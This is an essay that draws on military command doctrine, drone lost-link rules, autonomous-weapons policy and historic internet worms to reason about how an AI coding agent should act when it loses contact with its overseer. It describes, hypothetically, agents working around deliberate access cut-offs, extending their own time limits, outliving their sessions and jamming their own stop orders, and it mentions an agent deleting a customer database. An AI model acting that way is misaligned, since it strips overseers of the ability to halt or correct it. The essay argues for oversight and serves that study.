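The subordinate also needs to know the limits, including how much risk the superior will accept. The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023) warns that a subordinate may take a risk that looks reasonable locally but has wider consequences that only the superior can see. The superior also provides resources for the task, which in the Army's view include information and time as well as troops and equipment. Commanders also identify the decisions they reserve for themselves.

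During the 1991 Gulf War, an air wing based in Turkey planned its own raids. Its orders set three broad tasks, such as attacking air bases in northern Iraq, and assigned it a large area to work in. It had its own refuelling, rescue and radar-suppression aircraft, so it could launch attacks without outside help, and it flew 50 to 60 combat sorties a day. The central air command kept authority over the wing's operational plans and occasionally gave it a specific mission.

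Some authority passes to subordinates only under stated conditions. The Air Force expects units that disperse to small airfields to lose contact with headquarters, so it wants commanders to settle in advance who will then be in charge of what. In Air University's *JADO Command Philosophy, Distributed Headquarters, and Mission-Type Orders*, a collection of summaries of officers' research, Lieutenant Colonel Khalil Alzahrani recommends a similar approach to cyber defence. He would authorise local units in advance to respond to attacks within set parameters, because an attack can take effect in milliseconds, before approval could arrive from above.

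Under Army doctrine, subordinates follow an order until it no longer suits the situation. If there is time, they then report the change and recommend what to do. If they can't reach the commander, or an opportunity would pass before they got an answer, they must depart from the order. The new action has to serve the commander's intent, and they must weigh its benefits against the risk of disrupting the wider operation. They report what they have done when they can. As a loss-of-link rule, this is a demanding form of "continue", because the subordinate must keep pursuing the purpose, even if that means abandoning the instruction.

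After all this preparation, the order itself can be very short. Following the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lieutenant Colonel Marshall Webb and the crews of seven American military helicopters worked for a week under a three-word order, "go help Americans". They flew medical and rescue teams into New York and the Pentagon without asking for further guidance. The order was enough because the crews already knew their trade and it was obvious who needed help, whereas the coding agent had to guess what "Clean up old branches" meant.

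### Acting unless overruled

A superior who is still in contact can supervise without approving each step. Americans call the naval version "command by negation", and Australians call it "command by veto". The subordinate acts within set limits and keeps the superior informed, and the superior steps in only to change or cancel an action.

*Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* dates command by veto to between the Second World War and the 1950s. Radar gave a ship's captain more information to follow, while aircraft and guided weapons left less time to respond, and no captain could stay alert around the clock. So captains began to listen in while letting warfare officers make decisions, usually about using weapons. The Aegis combat system on Australian destroyers extends the idea to machines. The crew sets conditions in advance, and the system can fire at a threat that meets them unless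 a person intervenes. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons covers systems of this kind.

Under command by negation, a subordinate announces each action and proceeds unless a superior vetoes it. If an agent takes 200 actions in a night and each approval takes two minutes, waiting for approvals would take six hours and forty minutes. Announcing the actions instead adds almost no delay. But a veto is useful only if it arrives before the damage is done. For a deletion, the agent could announce its plan and wait ten minutes for objections, provided that somebody is awake to object.

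The two arrangements also differ when the link fails. An agent that needs permission stops, but one that may act unless overruled carries on, and it can't tell a broken link from approval. Navies largely avoid this problem because the captain is in the same room or on the same circuit. They also let subordinates act unless overruled mainly in defensive or routine actions, and a ship's commanding officer never delegates to a warfare officer the authority to launch a cruise missile. An AI agent that may act unless overruled should at least require a periodic sign that a person is listening, and go back to asking permission if the sign doesn't come.

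Armed forces also try to lose contact less often by planning which links to fall back on and in what order, usually called a PACE plan (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency). In his 2025 thesis *Communicating in a Degraded Environment*, as summarised by Air University, Major Salvatore Corrado urges headquarters to set up such plans and practise them in peacetime. If attacks cut every link, units work from the commander's intent until a reliable link returns. For the overnight coding agent, the order might be an app notification, then a text message, then a call to a colleague on duty, and finally an alarm in the company's operations room.

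A fallback link adds little if it fails for the same reason as the first. Two links that each fail one night in ten, for unrelated reasons, will both be down about one night in a hundred. If both depend on the same cellular network, they may both be down nearly one night in ten. The agent and the engineer also need to agree how long to wait before switching links, or the agent may text the engineer while the engineer is watching the app. Each added link also gives an intruder another way in, so it makes sense for the emergency link to carry only a stop order.

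### When silence means no

The US Air Force lists nuclear operations and some offensive cyber and space operations among the missions that don't suit mission command, because they require consistency and uniformity. Only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and crews may launch them only after receiving an authenticated order. Under this rule of positive authorisation, a crew that hears nothing does not fire, however well it thinks it understands the president's intent.

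The difference from ordinary mission command comes down to which mistake is worse. Let X be the loss if a subordinate acts when the superior would have refused, and Y the loss if the subordinate holds back when the superior would have agreed. If p is the chance that the superior would agree, acting without contact is better only when pY > (1 − p)X, which rearranges to

p > X/(X + Y).

If acting wrongly is as bad as waiting wrongly, the subordinate should act whenever the commander would more likely than not agree. If acting wrongly is 99 times worse, the subordinate must be more than 99% sure that the commander would agree. The two mistakes may be about equally bad for an officer who finds an undefended bridge, but a wrongful nuclear launch is far more than 99 times worse than a wrongful delay. An AI agent about to delete the only copy of a customer database should also hold off if its overseer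 doesn't reply.

Under positive authorisation, an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing everyone able to order it. Britain addresses this with the letters of last resort. Each new prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. The letters stay locked in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. Their contents are secret, but the options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgement and placing the submarine under an ally's command, which would give the crew a new overseer.

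Such a letter is a loss-of-link rule for one extreme case, and the hard part is knowing when it applies. The submarine's commander has to establish that the government is gone, not just that a radio has failed. One of the checks is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

An AI agent whose messages go unanswered faces a milder version of the problem facing a military subordinate who is out of contact. The engineer may be asleep, the network may be down, or the company may have cut off the agent's access on purpose. An agent that mistakes a deliberate cut-off for a network fault and looks for a way around it is defeating a stop order. To be safe, the agent should assume that lost access was intentional until someone with authority says otherwise.

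Methods suited to nuclear weapons can fail badly elsewhere. Strategic Air Command, the American force that prepared for nuclear war, planned most of its December 1972 bombing raids on North Vietnam from its headquarters in Nebraska. It sent bombers towards Hanoi from the same direction and at the same altitude on successive attacks, and barred crews from defensive manoeuvres on their bombing runs. The Air Force counted 24 B-52 bombers lost or damaged. The crews knew the instructions were adding to the losses, but headquarters disregarded their reports. A channel for sending orders is much less useful if nobody acts on the reports that come back.

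### The case for keeping control at the centre

Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, published in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, accept that units cut off from their superiors need to act on their own. They object to treating delegation as the right way to command in general. They would give each decision to whoever understands the situation best and can decide in time, whether that is an officer at the front or a staff officer far away. The Apollo 13 astronauts, for example, had to rely on engineers on the ground to work out how to improvise an air filter. A quick decision is also not necessarily a good one. Hill and Niemi point out that General Custer exercised mission command at the Little Bighorn, where he was defeated and killed.

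Hill and Niemi propose asking how fast decisions come, how complex the problems are, what drawbacks communication has and what failure would mean politically and strategically. For the overnight agent, the answers vary by action. Renaming a file on a copy of the codebase is simple and easily undone, so there's no reason to wake anyone. Moving live customer records is riskier, but the engineer can schedule it for the morning. Similarly, Hill and Niemi note that a commander in war can sometimes slow the pace of events instead of deciding faster.

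They also expect automation to shift important decisions to more senior people, because a junior officer can't usefully intervene if many machines act together at machine speed.

In *Mission Command in a Multi-Domain Littoral Environment*, published in the *Australian Army Journal*, Miller weighs central control against local initiative in coastal warfare. Satellites and helmet cameras have narrowed the gap between what a front-line officer and a distant commander can see. Modern attacks also depend on careful sequencing. In Ukraine, drones first survey a sector, then drones and artillery isolate and weaken the defenders before armoured vehicles close in. A unit that attacks too early is likely to be wiped out, however good its commander's reasons. But an enemy can cut, hack or fake communications, forces that transmit can give away their positions, and no commander can absorb everything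 the sensors collect. Miller concludes that armies should train for both styles of command and switch between them.

Supporters of delegation put more weight on those dangers. The Mitchell Institute (2026), an American air-power research centre, argues that relying on an unbroken connection to a central authority makes command brittle. Its paper, *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, cites the Battle of Britain, where widely shared information and decentralised decisions worked together. An earlier Mitchell Institute paper (2023) recommends spreading control across several places, so that a unit that loses contact with headquarters isn't entirely alone. A company could do this for its agents by naming deputies who can answer questions when the engineer is asleep.

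Decisions from the centre can also come too late even when the link works. In March 1994, French peacekeepers near the Bosnian town of Bihać came under artillery fire, and two NATO aircraft arrived within minutes of their request for help. The UN's special representative then took hours to decide whether to authorise a strike while seeking a political solution. Approval came at midnight, but bad weather and difficulty finding the targets again ended the mission. The Air Force presents this as a warning against senior officials holding on to authority. But the political stakes were high, and by Hill and Niemi's test that is a reason to keep a decision at the top.

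Better information can weaken delegation. Ramirez (2024), in *Mission Command*, describes senior American officers watching live high-definition video from Reaper drones, with many people involved in approving a strike. These officers have grown used to information they won't have against an enemy that can disrupt their communications. According to Air University's *Mission Command*, another collection of research summaries, Corrado argues in a thesis that senior leaders feel compelled to intervene when they see a subordinate deviate slightly from what they expected. Their constant oversight erodes trust and leaves subordinates less ready to decide for themselves.

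The German army provides some historical support for Corrado's worry that junior officers lose the ability to act alone. Stahel reports a study of three German divisions in the Second World War, which found little independent action at lower levels. Better communications, and commanders who led from the front, let superiors direct their subordinates closely. A 1944 training document put deviation from orders at 5%. But this may show only that junior officers had less need to act alone, not that they had lost the ability.

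Interruptions might make an officer timid, but they won't have that effect on an AI agent unless they carry over through training or stored memories. The overseer is more at risk, because an engineer who corrects every step gets little practice at writing instructions that work without correction, and won't find out whether their instructions do until the link fails. Matei and Reed (2025) argue in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage through AI-Driven Data Management* that different levels of command should have different information, with condensed reports going up and concise guidance coming down. A coding agent might send the engineer a short list of deletions and doubtful choices, and keep the full log for later.

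History can't settle whether delegation or central control works better. Military doctrine records accumulated practice, including details that formal models leave out, such as asking a subordinate to submit a plan. But nobody has run a controlled comparison of similar forces fighting the same battle under different command systems. Germany lost both world wars, but Miller notes that admirers of its command methods attribute the defeats to other causes. Manuals also use examples chosen to support their doctrine. The U.S. Army traces mission command to reforms after Prussia's defeat at Jena, which it misdates to 1809, while Stahel finds no direct line from those reforms to mission command and no golden age afterwards.

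### How far an AI agent resembles a subordinate

Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, suggest that a soldier could state a commander's intent to an autonomous swarm, as long as the soldier and the algorithm shared enough reference points. They want the Army to collect examples for this purpose. That would help with shared understanding, but mission command also assumes trust, accountability and judgement.

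An AI agent has part of the shared training. Like any programmer, it knows what a branch or a migration is, because it has learned from a vast amount of text. It usually lacks experience of the particular team, so it may not know that a colleague leaves unfinished work on the shared server for weeks. Written conventions and stored memories can fill some of this gap. Copies of one model are more alike than any two soldiers, which may help them coordinate but also makes them likely to misread an instruction in the same way.

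An agent can earn trust only in part. Army leaders direct subordinates closely until they have seen that they can do the job, and then allow them more freedom. An overseer can do the same by starting an agent on disposable copies and widening its permissions as it builds up a record. But the record may be a poor guide to how the agent will handle a different kind of task, and a new version of the model may behave differently, whereas an officer doesn't usually change so suddenly.

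Under Army doctrine, commanders can delegate authority but remain responsible for what their subordinates do, and subordinates answer to their commanders for how they use that authority. An AI agent can't be held personally accountable because it has no career to lose and can't be taken to court, so all of the responsibility stays with people. This could make overseers too cautious. The Air Force warns that commanders who have to answer for things reasonably beyond their control tend to protect themselves by withholding authority. Overseers in an office could similarly demand approval for everything an agent does.

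The evidence is thinnest on whether an agent can tell when its plan no longer fits. *When Users Change Their Mind* tested web agents only on changes that users announced, whereas an agent out of contact has to notice changes for itself, without seeing ones that aren't there. Stahel describes German generals in the Second World War who pursued their own plans on the pretext of following orders "to destroy the enemy". Similarly, an agent that took its purpose to be "a tidy codebase" could justify deleting almost anything.

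Mission command's preference for action is also a poor fit for AI agents. The Army tells subordinates who are unsure whether to ask first or seize a fleeting opportunity that they should act, if they can do so within the commander's intent. German doctrine treated indecision as a worse fault than a wrong decision. In battle, the enemy can exploit any delay. Most agents have no enemy, and waiting until morning only uses some computing time and delays the work. An agent that is out of contact and in doubt should therefore usually finish the work it can undo and leave the rest. The exceptions are tasks where waiting itself does harm, such as defending a network under attack or completing a migration that has locked customers out.

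## Rules and experience with uncrewed weapons that lose their link

An uncrewed aircraft that loses its link can rarely wait long for instructions, because it has to land before its fuel runs out. Before take-off, its operators therefore load a rule for it to follow if the link drops, usually a route. The aircraft typically carries on briefly in case the link comes back, then flies to a holding point and circles while it tries to reconnect. If that fails, it flies home and lands, or comes down in an empty area. Its transponder, which identifies it to air traffic control, can broadcast a code meaning "lost link" so that controllers keep other aircraft away. Many consumer drones follow a simpler rule and fly back to where they took off.

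Such a route home may be clear at take-off but run through a storm three hours later, so crews on long flights have to revise it as they go. The rule for the overnight migration also goes out of date once the first batch of records has moved.

The lost-link procedure can also fail. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in southern Maryland when its operators lost the link. The helicopter should have turned back by itself, but it flew about 23 miles toward Washington and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. After about half an hour, the operators regained control through another ground station and brought it back to base. The Navy blamed a software fault.

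Operators expect to lose a link now and then, so the more serious failure was in the fallback. Because a fallback runs only after something else fails, its own faults can stay hidden through hundreds of normal flights. The Navy got its helicopter back because it had a second way to reach the aircraft. A company can look for similar faults in an AI agent by deliberately cutting its connection while the agent works on a disposable copy of the codebase.

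Sometimes the only remaining option is to stop the aircraft from outside. In September 2009, US operators lost control of an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan. As it headed for the border, the Air Force sent a crewed fighter to shoot it down. Overseers can similarly stop a software agent by revoking its credentials or switching off its server. This costs much less than destroying an aircraft, and it also works without the agent's cooperation.

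### What the Pentagon required in 2012 and 2023

An armed drone also needs a rule about whom it may attack while it is out of contact. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, included one. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on an aircraft chosen by a pilot is semi-autonomous, even though nobody steers it.

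The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage new targets. They could still finish an attack on a target that an authorised person had already selected.

That sentence is missing from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the earlier version. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, annotated the new text in *NOTEWORTHY* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. The annotations don't mention the cut, but they cover only the changes Scharre considered most significant, so Scharre may have thought this one made little difference.

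Even under the 2012 text, a weapon that didn't comply with the sentence could go ahead if three senior officials approved it before development and again before fielding. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from this senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. A drone built to start choosing its own targets when an enemy jams its radio has such a mode, so it would normally need senior approval under either version.

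The cut matters more for a drone that is not supposed to choose targets but might do so through a fault when its link fails. The 2012 text required designers to rule this out. The 2023 text covers it only through a general duty to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, including those caused by jamming or degraded communications. A new glossary passage defines minimising as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's aims. It is harder for an outsider to check a judgement about acceptable risk than compliance with a specific prohibition.

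Both versions also limit how long a weapon may operate. The 2012 text required weapons to complete an attack within the time the commander intended. If a weapon could not, it had to end the attack or request operator input. The 2023 text adds limits on geographic area and other conditions. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. A weapon that has lost its link can't reach an operator, so the directive in effect requires it to stop when it reaches a limit.

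But a time limit doesn't determine what a weapon should do if it loses its link before the time is up. Suppose a commander sends an approved autonomous weapon to attack armoured vehicles in a ten-kilometre square for two hours, and the link fails after five minutes. Under those limits alone, the weapon could go on choosing targets for another hour and fifty-five minutes, and nobody could call it off.

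The 2023 revision also made human supervision more dependent on communications. The directive exempts some supervised autonomous weapons, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles, from senior review. In 2012 this exemption covered only the defence of crewed bases and vehicles by weapons located with their crews. Scharre notes that these crews could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 text extends the exemption to weapons located elsewhere on a network and to the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Operators must still be able to end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, but remote operators need a communications link to do so. The revision also removed the directive's only sentence devoted to the loss of such a link.

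Neither version of the directive applies to cyberspace, so neither would cover an AI agent that chose which enemy computers to break into, whether or not anyone could reach the agent.

### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a memorandum President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. It has no rule for lost links, but it requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a weapon that is out of contact, so a strict reading would rule out long periods without contact. The memorandum also orders the armed forces to adopt AI faster and forbids arrangements that let vendors switch off systems the military depends on.

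The deadline passed on 3 September. As of early December, no revised directive appears to have been published or reported. The Pentagon may have issued a new text without releasing it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. The 2023 text therefore remains the best public guide to American policy.

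US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum to warn about the risks of a rapid update. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building a command to use many more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by October 2027.

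According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a US Senate committee in June approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to allow supervision, intervention and termination. The weapons would also have to provide adequate monitoring data and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. A drone far from its operator can meet most of these requirements only while its link works. The bill would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could eventually show how often lost links lead to harm.

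A rule in a directive is weak evidence of what happens in practice. The deputy defence secretary can waive the directive's senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress now requires notification of waivers under the directive, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports a congressional watchdog's finding that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

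### Two answers to jamming in Ukraine

Lost links are routine in the war in Ukraine because both armies jam the radio signals that connect small attack drones to their pilots. In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which pilots steer using video from an on-board camera, failed to reach their targets. Jamming is only part of the reason, since the results also depend on the pilot's skill and the sector of the front.

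One response is to replace the radio link with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Radio jamming doesn't affect the cable, and the drone sends no radio signal for the enemy to trace. But the cable adds weight, which leaves less capacity for batteries or explosives, and it can snag or break. In 2025, fibre-optic drones commonly had a range of around 10 to 20 kilometres, though developers were extending it. The pilot stays in control until impact, so the drone doesn't have to make choices for itself. The 2023 directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, including wire-guided ones, and would probably also exclude a fibre-optic drone flown this way.

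Other designers let the drone fly the last stretch without a link. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the drone's computer then follows it even if jamming cuts the signal. In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated that autonomous navigation could raise drones' success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. This is a wartime estimate, not the result of a controlled trial, and developers have an interest in reporting good results. Still, even half that improvement would give armies a strong reason to buy such drones.

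On-board guidance can keep a drone on course after it loses its link while leaving the choice of target to a person. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia. The drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal, but operators selected the final target groups. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could also pursue a selected target after losing contact. The sentence the Pentagon dropped would have allowed a weapon to continue against a target that a person had selected.

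Some weapons may already go further and choose their own targets while out of contact. Ukrainian intelligence says a Russian drone, the V2U, can find, select and attack targets without an operator in places where radio control is impossible. A 2021 United Nations report described attacks in Libya by the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this. The public evidence for such weapons therefore comes largely from a wartime adversary's account and a contested case.

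A military can also use less autonomy than a weapon offers. By some measures, the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American arms company, could carry out a whole mission alone. But Anduril's head said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that an operator makes the final decision to attack. If the operator must approve each attack, a drone that loses its link has to hold fire.

### Whether a weapon out of contact may choose its targets

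Supporters of autonomy point out that an enemy can jam a link, and so can stop any weapon that must halt when it loses contact. Keeping in contact can also endanger the operator, because the enemy can trace radio transmissions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also describes pressure to develop autonomous weapons if competitors do, as well as growing calls from other states and campaign groups for regulation or a ban.

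Opponents worry that a weapon that has lost its link will continue an attack that a person would have called off. The laws of war require attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, and they forbid attacks on soldiers who have surrendered. An operator watching a video feed may notice a white flag or a school bus, but can't stop the attack once the link is lost. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons designed to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on their use and human supervision, so that people could intervene and deactivate them in time.

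Autonomy that switches on only when the link fails is also a problem because enemy jamming or a broken antenna then determines when human judgement drops out. The commander may have approved the mission assuming that an operator would be watching. If a military wants a weapon to choose targets alone, it should make that decision before launch and set limits for a mission with no contact at all.

The longer a weapon is out of contact, the more likely it is that the target somebody chose is no longer a legitimate one, perhaps because soldiers have abandoned a vehicle and civilians have approached it. Suppose the chance of such a change is 1% each minute. The chance that it has happened is then about 0.2% after ten seconds without contact and about 18% after twenty minutes. These figures are invented, and the rate on a real battlefield wouldn't be constant, but they show why finishing the last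 few seconds of an attack is easier to justify than continuing a long search.

The passage of time can also make it unclear which targets the person chose. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that its aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The commander approved an attack on that formation, so it isn't clear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks. Under the 2023 directive, a particular formation counts as a specific target group, but the class of all tanks of a certain model doesn't. The commander can reassess and decide if the link still works; otherwise, the designers and planners have to settle the question before launch.

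The 2012 rule looks like a sensible compromise for most attacks, since it lets a weapon continue its final approach despite jamming but not choose new targets. The case for letting a weapon choose new targets after losing its link is strongest in defence against incoming missiles, where waiting can kill people on a ship and the targets are objects. It is weakest when the weapon is searching for people, because a wrong choice is irreversible and holding fire often means only a missed opportunity. Supporters would reply that missed opportunities can lose battles, and that artillery fired into the same area might kill more bystanders. This reply has some merit, but it depends on the weapon reliably telling soldiers from civilians, and there is little public evidence that it can.

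### From drones to software agents

The distinction between finishing an approved attack and choosing a new target applies to ordinary software too. Suppose the engineer has approved deleting 14 named branches and the link drops after the sixth. The agent could reasonably delete the other eight, but it shouldn't delete a fifteenth just because it looks similar. An instruction like "clean up old branches" is closer to permission to attack any tank of a certain model.

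Approval can also go out of date in software. If a colleague adds work to one of the eight branches after the engineer approves the list, the agent should not delete that branch. Outdated approval is easier to detect in software than on a battlefield, because the agent can check whether a branch still matches the version the engineer saw. Unlike a drone strike, a deletion can also be reversed if the agent keeps a copy of the branch.

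Ukraine's two responses to jamming have rough equivalents for companies that use AI agents. A company can give an agent a more dependable link, such as a connection that stays up when the office network fails, which is more useful if the agent will need new decisions from its overseers. It can also let the agent finish a short, approved piece of work without contact, which may be enough if the remaining steps are predictable. Most companies can also let an agent stop when it loses its link, because no enemy is trying to jam it.

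Holding still is safer for most software than for an aircraft, except in cases like the half-finished migration. But it also makes an agent easier to forget. A drone that loses contact eventually lands or crashes, usually within an hour if it is small and battery-powered. An agent on a rented server can keep working for as long as somebody pays the bill, which may happen automatically.

Fuel limits a drone's flight time even if its designers set no time limit, and a drone normally can't refuel itself in flight. An agent with permission to renew its credentials or buy more computing time could extend its own time limit. Fuel also limits how far a drone can travel from its launch point, while an agent can reach a server on another continent in under a second. If an agent has started jobs on a dozen machines before its link drops, each job needs its own time limit.

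## Worms their makers could not recall

Each copy of a worm is a job that can start more jobs on other people's machines, so a worm's maker can lose track of it far faster than an engineer loses track of an agent with a dozen jobs running. None of the makers of the five worms described here is known to have had a way to recall the copies, though one of them wanted to within hours.

### A warning that arrived two days late

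On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet, which at the time linked about 60,000 computers. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, describes his aim as showing that the networks' security was weak. He wanted the worm to spread widely but use so little computing time that nobody would notice it. He included a check to keep copies from piling up on the same machine. Each copy would also stop running when somebody shut down its computer, which typically happened every week or two.

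Copies reached machines that already had one more often than Morris expected, so far more duplicates got past the check, and computers slowed down or crashed. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) records that the load on one machine at the University of Utah reached 100 within about an hour, compared with a normal load below 10. The shutdowns amounted to a form of expiry, but they took a week or two, which was too slow to help against an overload that built up in an hour.

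Spafford found no mechanism in the program for halting its spread. When Morris realised what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list at 3:34 a.m. with three steps for stopping the worm. Morris couldn't stop the copies himself, so he was relying on strangers across the country to do it. They had little reason to trust the message, which came from a made-up address and ended "Hope this helps, but more, I hope it is a hoax."

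Few of them saw the warning in time anyway. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, write that it did almost no good, because it was stuck at one relay computer for 20 hours and took another six to reach MIT. The delay was probably longer, since the timestamps they reproduce show the message arriving at MIT on Saturday morning, about 50 hours after the friend sent it. By then, programmers at Berkeley and Purdue had published their own remedies.

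The worm had overloaded many of the machines that carried the mail, and some administrators had switched off mail to protect themselves. Eichin and Rochlis call switching it off a serious mistake, because it cut sites off from the information they needed to fix the problem. A warning that Spafford sent at 8:18 that morning didn't reach the University of Maryland until 9 p.m. A Berkeley programmer worked out one of the flaws the worm was using, but colleagues didn't read his email about it for more than twelve hours. The telephone worked better for researchers at MIT and Berkeley.

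An AI agent could block its own stop order in much the same way, for instance by flooding the company's network with requests, so the engineer's fallback link shouldn't depend on that network.

Most of the disconnected machines were back online by 8 November, although monitors recorded infection attempts by leftover copies until early December. News reports said the worm had infected 6,000 computers. *With Microscope and Tweezers* traces that number to an interview in which MIT staff guessed that the worm had infected 10% of their own machines. Spafford estimates that it infected less than 5% of the internet, or fewer than 3,000 computers. The worm destroyed no data, but the court estimated that dealing with it cost each affected site between $200 and more than $53,000.

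Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The Second Circuit held that prosecutors had to prove he meant to access the computers without permission, but not that he meant to cause a loss.

### Ten minutes on a Saturday

The Slammer worm began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Their fuller study, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), found that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, which they consider a minimum because their monitors couldn't see every infected machine.

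A worm needs a little over 16 doublings to grow from one machine to 75,000. At 8.5 seconds per doubling, Slammer would have taken about two minutes and twenty seconds. It took longer because it soon clogged the networks it was using, but an administrator woken by an alarm would still have been too late. Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled every 37 minutes, so it would need about ten hours for the same growth, which gives people time to work out what is happening and warn others.

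Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which Moore and colleagues consider a quick response. Blocking relieved the networks, but it came long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Conditions were unusually good for blocking, because the traffic was easy to recognise and few essential services used the same route. Blocking a service that people depended on could have done more harm than the worm.

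A stop order from Slammer's maker would also have come too late to keep it off most machines, but it might still have been worth sending. Slammer had no code for damaging the computers it infected. It did harm by overloading networks and disabling database servers, and it disrupted some of Bank of America's cash machines, emergency-call terminals in Bellevue, Washington, and airline flights. Halting every copy after ten minutes might have shortened or prevented much of this disruption, but the order would have had to get through networks that Slammer had jammed.

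So the value of a late stop depends on whether the harm is still going on. Stopping the coding agent at PocketOS after nine seconds would have saved nothing, because the database was already gone. An agent overloading a server is more like Slammer, so the engineer should stop it even an hour late.

Preparation would have helped more than any response. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months before the outbreak. Moore and colleagues conclude that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic, because administrators can't react in time.

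### A repair its maker couldn't correct

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster infected more than 100,000 Windows computers in a week. A second worm, Welchia, appeared on 18 August and used the same flaw. It removed Blaster from the machines it reached and tried to install Microsoft's official patch. Its maker apparently wanted to help, but Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks. ITBusiness.ca's *Fear of a white hat* reported that it had severely slowed computer systems at Air Canada and several other companies.

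The Welchia worm brought web services on 50,000 US Navy PCs to a near standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). The Navy already had the patch and planned to start rolling it out that week, but was still testing it because earlier patches had caused problems. A Navy official said afterwards that it would have been better to install the patch two days earlier.

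Welchia's maker was arguably right that organisations were patching too slowly. But the Navy could test the patch on a few machines first, install it at a quiet time and stop if something broke. Welchia's maker could do none of this after releasing the worm, even if they read about the Navy's trouble in the news.

Efforts to contain Welchia also caused disruption. In September, the US State Department lost access for nine hours to the database it uses to check visa applicants for criminal or terrorist links, and it issued no visas until access returned. CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System* reported that a virus had crippled the database. The department later said the worm had never reached the database, according to IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*. Staff had cut off the database's network as a precaution. That may have been sensible given what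 they knew, but it shows how disruptive a shutdown can be when nobody is sure how far a program has spread.

The idea of a helpful worm was already familiar. Bontchev wrote in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* that some well-known researchers kept insisting that self-copying programs could do useful work. Researchers at Xerox had run such programs on their own network years earlier. *White Worms Don't Work* (2006), by Weaver and Ellis, describes repeated proposals to use worms to fight other worms and update systems.

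The security specialist Bruce Schneier argues that spreading software by worm is a bad method, whatever the worm is meant to do. In *Benevolent Worms*, Schneier (2008) says that good software distribution lets people choose what they install, adapts to each machine, is easy to stop or undo, and leaves a clear record of what went where. A worm runs without consent and keeps going until something halts it. In an earlier post with the same title, Schneier (2005) says that self-propagating systems can't be shut down when somebody finds a problem.

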